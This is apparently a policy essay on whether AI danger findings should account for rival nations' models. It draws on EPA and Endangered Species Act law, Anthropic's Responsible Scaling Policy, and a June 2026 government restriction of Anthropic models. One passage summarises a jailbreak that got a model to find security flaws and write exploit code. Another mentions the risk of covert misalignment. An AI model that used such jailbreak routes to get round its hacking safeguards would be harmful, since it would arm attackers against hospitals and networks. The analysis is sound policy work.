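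Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed. American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases, he wrote, and the law covered only new vehicles. About 80% of emissions came from outside the United States, so increases abroad would probably exceed any American cut. The challengers' experts said other countries would follow an American lead, but Roberts thought this fanciful.

The ruling on standing established only that Massachusetts could bring its case, and did not limit what the EPA could consider when making a finding. It is also a poor guide to the misuse of AI. Carbon dioxide from Detroit adds to the warming caused by carbon dioxide from Shanghai, but a criminal who already has a Chinese hacking model may gain little from an American one. The EPA had argued that the American share of emissions was small, not that someone else would emit the same gas if Americans didn't. The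 ruling fits loss of control better, because a second unreliable model adds to the risk from the first.

The other part of the case, about what the EPA may consider, is more useful here. The agency had argued that unilateral regulation might weaken the President's efforts to persuade key developing countries to cut their emissions. It also said that voluntary programmes were already under way and that rules for vehicles would be a piecemeal approach to a global problem.

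Stevens called this "a laundry list of reasons not to regulate". The Act let the head of the EPA exercise judgment only about whether a pollutant contributes to dangerous pollution, and the agency's reasons had nothing to do with that. The President's broad powers in foreign affairs did not include refusing to carry out domestic law. Congress had also given climate diplomacy to the State Department, and the EPA had not shown that it had consulted the department about its decision. If the science was too uncertain for a judgment, the agency could say so, but it could not decline to decide because it preferred not to regulate.

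The majority did not discuss the offsetting growth in foreign emissions again in this part of its opinion. Its reasoning seems to rule out considering that growth in a finding too, because American cars contribute to the pollution whether or not Chinese power stations contribute more.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, thought the EPA could postpone its judgment for foreign policy reasons, since the Act did not list the permissible reasons for waiting. But he agreed that a judgment, once made, had to be about whether the gases endanger the public. The justices therefore disagreed about whether the EPA could delay, but none of them argued that it could declare greenhouse gases harmless because a finding of danger would complicate talks with China.

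If a rule forbade an AI evaluator to adjust its findings for rivals' progress, the evaluator could likewise delay a finding or never run the tests. Such a rule therefore needs an accompanying duty to make findings, preferably by a deadline.

The majority expressly left open whether policy concerns could influence what the EPA did after making a finding. The case supports keeping foreign policy out of the finding but does not rule out considering it when deciding how to respond.

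### Whitman v. American Trucking

An earlier opinion by Scalia supports blindness more firmly. In 1997 the EPA tightened its national limits on ozone and on particles in the air. Trucking companies, other businesses and several states argued that the agency should have considered the cost of the new limits. The Act required the agency to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held without dissent that this wording barred the agency from considering cost.

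The challengers made a good argument that a very strict limit might close whole industries and make workers poorer, which would damage their health and could cancel out the benefit of cleaner air. The argument that halting a model would deprive network defenders of a useful tool is of the same kind. Scalia accepted that regulation could harm health in this way, but said Congress had dealt with the problem elsewhere. States could consider cost when deciding which polluters had to cut their emissions, and the original Act let the EPA postpone deadlines for plants essential to public health. He wrote that cost was "so full of potential for canceling the conclusions drawn from direct health effects" that Congress would have mentioned it if it had wanted the agency to use it in setting the limits.

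If findings of danger took rivals' progress into account, testers might spend weeks establishing that a model can break into hospital networks, and a single Chinese release could then reverse their finding that the model is dangerous.

Whitman also shows that a blind standard still requires judgment. The challengers pointed out that ozone and particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so the EPA can't draw the line using science alone. The Supreme Court let the agency make such judgments of degree. Someone must likewise decide whether an AI model becomes dangerous when it can take over a network in four hours or in forty, and that choice isn't purely technical even when rivals are left out of it.

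### The 2026 repeal

*Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, recounts the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding. The agency concluded that vehicle emissions added to global greenhouse-gas pollution, which it reasonably expected to endanger public health and welfare. It put the vehicles' share at 4.3% of annual global emissions. That was smaller than the contributions it usually dealt with, but it reasoned that every contributor had to do its part, because otherwise each could point to the others and nobody would act.

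In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding and repealed all the greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles that depended on it. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives three grounds, each of which the agency considers sufficient. First, the agency now reads the Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. Second, it argues that Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide a question as important as climate policy, and has not done so here. The third ground is futility, for which small marginal effects matter.

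The EPA estimated what would happen if all American vehicles stopped emitting greenhouse gases. Warming by 2100 would be about 0.037°C lower than otherwise, and the sea would rise about 1.4 centimetres less. It compared the temperature figure with the variability in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025, which was 0.14°C, almost four times as large. Actual standards would achieve less, because they apply only to new vehicles and don't eliminate emissions. Assuming they would achieve half as much, the EPA put the effect at about 0.019°C.

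The EPA used these figures to argue that Congress would not have designed the provision for a problem that vehicle standards could barely affect. It also argued that keeping the standards would be unreasonable even if the endangerment finding were valid, because their costs were enormous and their benefits too small to matter. In its *Final Rule* summary, the agency puts the savings from repeal at more than $1.3 trillion.

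The same rule limits the use of foreign emissions. Under its new reading of the law, the EPA must find that the American vehicles the law covers contribute to the dangerous pollution "without relying on international emissions not covered by the statute." So the EPA can't use foreign emissions to establish the danger, but those emissions still make an American cut look tiny by comparison. An AI evaluator who did the same would leave Chinese models out when estimating the total danger but include them when estimating what a halt could achieve, so hardly any model from one country would seem worth stopping.

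However, the repeal is not a clear example of a finding that takes rivals into account. The EPA concluded that it had no authority to act on the question and that acting would do little good. It made no new scientific finding and did not conclude that greenhouse gases are harmless. People who want findings based on the evidence alone could accept futility as an argument about whether to act and still object to withdrawing the finding because of it.

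The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, which was also the deadline for challenging it. Opponents had already filed petitions in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*. Another firm, Davis Polk, expects the litigation to reach the Supreme Court, where the justices could revisit the 2007 decision. JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA’s Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* notes that the administration highlighted that decision's dissents in its repeal. A decision on the futility ground would be the most relevant to AI. If the courts uphold the repeal only on the meaning of "air pollution", the ruling will offer almost no guidance on marginal effects.

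### Where the analogy fails

In both Supreme Court cases the justices were interpreting a statute. They ruled that Congress had told the EPA to ignore cost or foreign policy, not that doing so is wise. In Whitman, Scalia relied partly on other provisions of the same Act that do allow the agency to consider cost. Congress has told agencies to ignore such considerations when making some findings, including decisions to list species under the Endangered Species Act, and it could do the opposite for AI. If it told evaluators to compare American models with Chinese ones, courts would presumably enforce that.

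No statute governs most AI findings. Executive Order 14409 does not specify whether the NSA director should consider rivals, and Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law. A citizen who suspected that the NSA had cleared a model because of China could not point to any statutory test the agency had violated, and probably could not read the finding either. The precedents can help people design AI findings, but they don't bind the officials who make them.

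An endangerment finding forces the EPA to regulate, so an official who dislikes regulation has a strong reason to avoid making one. A finding under the executive order leads to early government access and cooperation, both of which a company can decline. In principle, this makes it easier to judge an AI model on the evidence alone, because an evaluator can report a dangerous capability without committing the government to a halt. In practice, officials have restricted models even though the order doesn't require it, so an evaluator might still worry about how they would respond to a positive finding.

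### Would a blind finding mislead?

Critics object that people will misunderstand findings that ignore rival nations' progress. If an evaluator announces that an American model can take over hospital networks, many people will assume that stopping the model would make hospitals safe. That assumption is mostly wrong when thousands of people already have an equivalent Chinese model.

"This model can take over a hospital network" is a claim about the model, and it can be true even if a halt would achieve very little. Similarly, greenhouse gases could endanger the public, as the EPA found in 2009, even if the agency's 2026 estimate that vehicle standards can achieve very little is also right.

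Evaluators can reduce the confusion by stating in every finding that they have not estimated how much harm a halt would prevent. They could do this without knowing anything about Chinese models. They could also name the capability and the test conditions instead of just calling the model dangerous. Some officials and journalists would still ignore the caveat.

The objection is much stronger if a finding automatically triggers a halt, because the evaluator would then in effect be deciding that a halt was worthwhile without asking what it would achieve. The EPA now makes a similar complaint about its own 2009 finding, saying that the Clean Air Act does not let it issue a finding that triggers a duty to regulate without also working out the regulations. People who want blind findings should therefore be wary of automatic halts, or at least want someone to be able to override them.

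A rival-adjusted finding can mislead people too. A hospital that hears that a new model is below the threshold may conclude that it has nothing new to defend against, when the evaluator meant only that attackers could already get something similar. This mistake seems worse to me than an official overestimating the value of a halt, because the official can ask for a comparison with Chinese models before ordering one, while the hospital has no reason to ask about a danger it hasn't heard of.

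## The case for a blind finding and a separate decision about rivals

A middle position divides the job in two. The evaluator reports what the model can do, without considering what other countries have. A different, publicly named person then decides whether to halt the model. That person may let it go ahead because a rival has a similar one, but must give this reason openly.

People on both sides could accept separating the finding from the decision, though those who think a halt would be pointless would have to let the evaluator publish an alarming finding, and those who think rivals are an excuse would have to accept that the model may go on sale anyway.

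It also matters who makes the second decision. OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards include a public acknowledgement, but the same company makes both the finding and the decision to lower them, even if it documents the two separately.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has the most developed version of this design of any company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic first published the policy in 2023, rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

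The rewrite dropped a well-known promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic pledged not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now says it made that promise "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

That description makes the old policy sound stricter than it was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of competitors. In the 2023 version, the footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened it into the clause described earlier, about developers that pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

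The old policy already let Anthropic plan weaker safeguards because of rivals, so the bigger change is to its default plan. Anthropic used to plan strong safeguards for future models, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now plans weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower the safeguards it already had.

Anthropic's reason is the one given earlier, that if a careful developer pauses, careless ones will set the pace of AI development. Anthropic adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

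The policy therefore has two sets of measures for each capability threshold: those Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should take. At the threshold for automated AI research, for instance, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models from theft by very well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and close monitoring of its own AI development, but not that level of protection.

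The thresholds use baselines that a rival's new model would not change. The baseline for help with designing new chemical or biological weapons is a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". For automated AI research, the baseline is the pace of progress Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to the research.

### Reporting absolute risk, and relying on marginal risk

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. For each kind of threat, it has to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models, so the finding is blind to rivals' progress.

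Anthropic may then argue that it should go ahead anyway. It defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower "keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic doesn't define "unavoidably". The word could exclude many risks, such as those from another American company's closed model, because the government could restrict that model.

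If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it has to disclose four things:

- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors
- how those comparisons affected its risk assessment
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research
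- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The fourth is the most unusual, because it requires a company that uses its competitors as a reason to proceed to show that it also tried to change the conditions that gave it the excuse.

Normally the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. If marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

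These rules could separate the finding from the decision more cleanly. Anthropic's own experts draft the risk assessment, and two executives decide both whether it is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Trust take part in the decision only when marginal risk plays a major role, and the policy doesn't specify who judges whether it does. An argument could be important enough to require the four disclosures, yet the executives could consider it too minor for a vote.

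There is also a wider gap, because marginal risk analysis covers the argument that the danger exists anyway but doesn't obviously cover the argument that a halt would let a rival win. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). That is a claim about the benefits of continuing. Every Risk Report already has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and this explanation needs only the usual two signatures. Anthropic could therefore continue mainly because of China without needing the vote.

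### When competitors give Anthropic a reason to stop

Appendix A of the policy has three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour would make Anthropic do more. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic can find that its work has crossed this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also do so if AI progress is running at double its normal pace, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by about 81.

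| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can strongly argue that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay if necessary |
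| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Rivals' progress plays a sensible role in the scenario where Anthropic leads. A developer that is well ahead can hold back a dangerous model without ceding the same capability to a rival, so it has less excuse for proceeding. If a competitor catches up, Anthropic's duty to delay ends, but any finding that its model is dangerous still stands.

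The scenario about strong competitors is much easier to escape because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. A single careless company, American or Chinese, stops it from applying. The upleveling scenario avoids this weakness because it applies if even one competitor is good, but it never requires a delay.

The appendix doesn't promise a delay in the situation that worries people most, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the scenarios don't cover. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in a note on version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

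Appendix A also doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when it doesn't know what its competitors have, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Under the old policy, the strong safeguards stayed in place when Anthropic lacked evidence about rivals.

### Karnofsky's defence and the criticism from GovAI

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it mainly as a way to get more honest findings. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect it against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Staff therefore had a strong reason to argue that a model had not crossed the threshold. He expects reports to be franker if their findings carry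 no automatic penalty.

One of the best arguments for separating the finding from the decision doesn't depend on competition with China. If a finding of danger automatically stops a company's main product, everyone who wants to sell that product will contest the finding. When someone else decides later whether the model can proceed, those people can argue openly for that outcome without disputing the test results.

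Karnofsky also argues that it is very hard to specify in advance when a unilateral pause would be wise. He thinks a pause in today's political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors, but he doesn't rule one out. He regards the commitments in Appendix A mostly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and expects them to do little good or harm.

Williams and Freund, GovAI researchers writing in their own names, began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep its pause commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when that was false. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more, which is the option they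 prefer.

Their criticisms are still serious. They think Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. Because a pause would have required a sacrifice, it would also have been a credible signal that the danger was real. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release won't provoke the same reaction. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reporting. They also say that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

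They also object that Anthropic largely judges its own work. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic has sought some reviews voluntarily.

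Those voluntary reviews suggest that removing the penalty for finding danger is not enough to ensure honest reporting. In its February 2026 report, the first under the new policy, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but its argument was inadequate even though a finding of higher risk would no longer have forced it to pause.

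### Has Anthropic relied on marginal risk yet?

Anthropic seems not to have needed the argument in either of its first two Risk Reports, because it did not rate the main risks as high.

The second report came out in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's cybersecurity content, notes that two of the four threat assessments became more severe but that neither rose above "low". One of the two, misalignment in high-stakes settings, had been "very low" in February. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic discussed both absolute and marginal risk. However, only using marginal risk to justify a release, rather than just discussing it, can trigger the extra disclosures and the vote.

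The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also rests its argument on eight numbered claims, none of which compares Anthropic's models with a competitor's. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

Anthropic also revised one of its February conclusions after learning something new about its own safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how filters against bioweapons requests had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Once Anthropic knew this, it took a less favourable view of its earlier position. Any supporter of blind findings would accept that reason for changing a finding, and it is a much better one than a rival's release in Beijing.

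The next report could be harder to write. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* how close the call was. Anthropic had said publicly that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the unredacted figures that it was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

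On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

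Karnofsky's argument fits this episode fairly well. Anthropic declared a threshold met based on forecasts instead of waiting for more data, and the declaration did not oblige it to stop. But companies also have legal reasons to be candid in a prospectus, so the new policy may not explain Anthropic's candor. The middle position also needs more openness than a determination that investors have to find in a long filing.

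It is unclear whether this triggers Appendix A. Anthropic would have to delay as the leading developer only if it had a highly capable model, or was about to have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close. It did not say which future models it meant or when it expected them. Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 and may be the first in which marginal risk matters.

### Who would decide for a country?

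A company's board can decide how much risk the company will take, but has no special authority to decide how much risk a country should accept to stay ahead of China. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He wants a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

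Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Amodei treats Chinese competition as a reason not to pause, but Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

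Both men take China into account, but they reach opposite conclusions about a pause. They disagree about how China would respond and how long it will take to make very advanced AI safe, and no test of an American model could settle those questions. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone who answers to voters.

### The Endangered Species Act

American law already separates a finding of danger from permission to go ahead despite it. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the interior secretary decides whether a species is in danger of extinction, except for most marine species, which the commerce secretary handles. Both must decide "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". Commercial data means things like records of trade in an animal's skins, not the cost of protecting the animal. Congress added the word "solely" in 1982 to keep economic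 considerations out of these decisions.

The Act does require the secretary, before deciding whether to list a species, to take into account any efforts by a state or foreign nation to protect it, such as controlling predators or preserving habitat. If Mexico does enough to protect the forest where an American bird spends the winter, the bird may not be in danger. Clearing the forest would put the bird in more danger and strengthen the case for listing it. The secretary can't refuse to list the bird on the grounds that Mexico will wipe it out anyway.

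An AI evaluator could make the same distinction. If a Chinese programmer releases free software that makes an American model much better at hacking, the evaluator should test the model with that software, because it changes what the model can do. A Chinese model that can do the same hacking changes only what halting the American model would achieve.

Once a species is listed, federal agencies must ensure that their projects are not likely to jeopardise its survival. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the almost finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, because the dam threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Congress responded that year by creating the Endangered Species Committee, often known as the God Squad.

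The committee consists of six senior officials, including the interior and agriculture secretaries and the head of the EPA, plus a representative of each affected state. To grant an exemption, at least five members must conclude, among other things, that the project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species. They must also require measures to reduce the harm. The species stays on the list and keeps its other protections.

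The committee granted only two exemptions between 1978 and the end of 2024. One was for Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, with conditions to protect whooping cranes. The other, in 1992, covered 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in Oregon that threatened the northern spotted owl, but the government abandoned it after a legal challenge. The committee refused to exempt Tellico in 1979, though Congress later passed a law exempting the dam. Agencies usually found a way to change their projects first, so the low number of exemptions doesn't prove that the committee was strict.

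The Act also has a much easier route to an exemption, which the committee must grant if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security, whatever the alternatives or benefits. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least once a quarter, and in March 2026 it exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico after the defense secretary made such a finding.

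Anyone designing a similar committee for AI should think hard before copying that clause. An official could claim that almost any halt would help China and so harm national security. The ordinary tests, about alternatives and benefits, would then rarely apply.

### Two statements about one model

Take the invented example from earlier once more, with attackers finding the two models about equally useful and the evaluator measuring the domestic one against a world without AI. The evaluator might publish this:

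> This model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. By itself, it would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.10% to about 0.30%. That increase of 0.20 percentage points exceeds our limit of 0.10. We did not consider other countries' models or estimate how much harm a halt would prevent.

A cabinet secretary might then sign this:

> I accept the finding that this model is dangerous. Thousands of people already have a foreign model that would be about as useful to attackers. Releasing this one would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 0.30% to 0.33%. I am allowing the release because I expect the benefits to network defenders to outweigh that increase. The developer must keep its filters against hacking requests. My permission ends in six months unless I renew it in writing.

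A rival-adjusted finding would need only one sentence, reporting that the model adds 0.03 points and does not cross the threshold. No official would have to accept the danger, explain the benefits or sign anything.

When the evaluator and the secretary issue separate statements, critics know which one to dispute. If they can show that the foreign model is unreliable, the chance of an attack before the release was lower than 0.30%, and the release adds more than 0.03 percentage points. The secretary would then have to reconsider, but the evaluator would not. A hospital needs both statements, because the evaluator's figure leaves out the foreign model and only the secretary's statement gives the total of 0.33%.

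### If the override becomes routine

The main objection is that the secretary will sign the same statement every time. Some rival nearly always has something comparable, or soon will, and no politician wants the blame for falling behind. Attackers would then get the same models as under rival-adjusted findings. The public might even be worse off if the testing programme persuaded people that someone was stopping the dangerous models.

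As a prediction about releases, this could easily be right. The Endangered Species Act provides only limited reassurance, because each dam or timber sale needed its own justification, whereas the argument about China applies to almost every advanced American model. An AI committee would probably receive many more requests for exemptions, each easier to write.

But even an official who always overrides leaves the finding intact, so hospitals can still prepare for the attack and other governments can still read the warning. Each override also leaves a signed statement of reasons. If the official promises benefits to defenders in the first six statements and those benefits never appear, a journalist or a member of Congress can point this out before the seventh. They would have much less evidence for that criticism if the record held only findings that nothing crossed the threshold.

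This answer depends on publication. If both documents are secret, an override does make the finding meaningless to everyone outside government, and the only difference left is that a few officials know what they have approved. Even publication may not be enough, as Williams and Freund's doubts about the effect of an alarming Risk Report suggest.

A decision-maker who takes rivals seriously can also choose something between a full halt and an unconditional release. Despite his views on pausing, Amodei committed Anthropic to an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a significantly better model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping up this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic also announced a six-week delay to one large training run, which Lifland estimates would postpone dangerous capabilities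 by only two or three days. The effects are small, but the commitments show that citing China need not end every discussion about slowing down.

The override is most likely to become a formality if the official can use it without good evidence about the rival. Anthropic's Appendix A has this problem because the company has no duty to delay when it can't tell what its competitors are doing. A stricter rule would keep the model on hold until the official showed that a comparable rival model existed and that attackers could use it in practice. The official might still approve most models, but would have to prove the claim about rivals each time.

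## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models from the American developer Anthropic, without any agreed rule for weighing what rivals' models could do. Anthropic objected that other models could already do what had alarmed officials, and later named a Chinese model as one of them. Officials feared that Chinese and Russian military intelligence would get hold of Anthropic's models. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

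### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

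Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous hacking requests and block them. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. This "safety margin" meant that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would probably still not get anything dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had Fable 5 work on code that contained security flaws. It identified several of the flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

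Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the government learned of the jailbreak. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

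The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that people could easily get the same results from other models. Officials rejected this argument and insisted that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The rule did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone.

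Comparison with other models was central to Anthropic's public defence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The statement named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but no Chinese model, and it didn't mention the exploit code.

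Anthropic also made arguments that did not depend on anyone else's models. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that every company's safeguards had narrow weaknesses, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic also said it supported letting the government block unsafe models, but under a clear process set out in law.

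### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if the letter named a danger without giving evidence for it.

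The fear was reasonable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported offensive capabilities give it "a factual basis in public record". The order's reach surprised the law firm's lawyers more. A licence requirement on these grounds for every foreign person worldwide had no precedent, and the Commerce Department had told companies in three earlier opinions that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

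The government's argument depends on two claims: that the underlying model would give foreign spies something they lack, and that they might gain access to it. Anthropic largely accepts the first claim, describing Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and as "uniquely attractive to malicious actors".

Officials could cite more than the jailbreak to support the second claim. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 trusted organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, the company named in other news reports, said there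 was no basis for linking it with China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

This history may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, even though the jailbreak was of Fable 5. An attacker with access to Mythos 5 would have had fewer safeguards to get past, so the government had reason to care about who was on the list.

Officials also considered the jailbreak much more serious than Anthropic did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their concern that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, GPT-5.5's ability to find a few of the same flaws would hardly matter. But the article gives no example of Fable 5 output that only a more advanced model could have produced.

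The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, assessed the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* quotes her as saying, "That is not a guardrail bypass." She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that researchers had assembled its output by hand into scripts for testing fixes. She also concluded that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model less useful to defenders.

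The administration also criticized Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, and that its staff had said chief executive Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to the company said there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call contained no details of the problem. Several sources said the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order, but a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

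A company's slow replies don't make its model better at hacking, so complaints like these don't belong in a finding about what the model can do. They could reasonably influence a decision about whether to order a halt, because a government has to decide whether it trusts the company to maintain its safeguards.

### GLM-5.2 and the two arguments about China

A day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and drew attention to his own model's openness. Businesses that had just lost Fable 5 had a new reason to consider a Chinese model that Washington couldn't switch off.

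GLM-5.2 impressed many people in Silicon Valley. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that it could match models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. According to Tom's Hardware, it scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 85.0 for Opus 4.8, 84.0 for GPT-5.5 and 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family entirely on Huawei chips, which makes American limits on chip sales look less effective.

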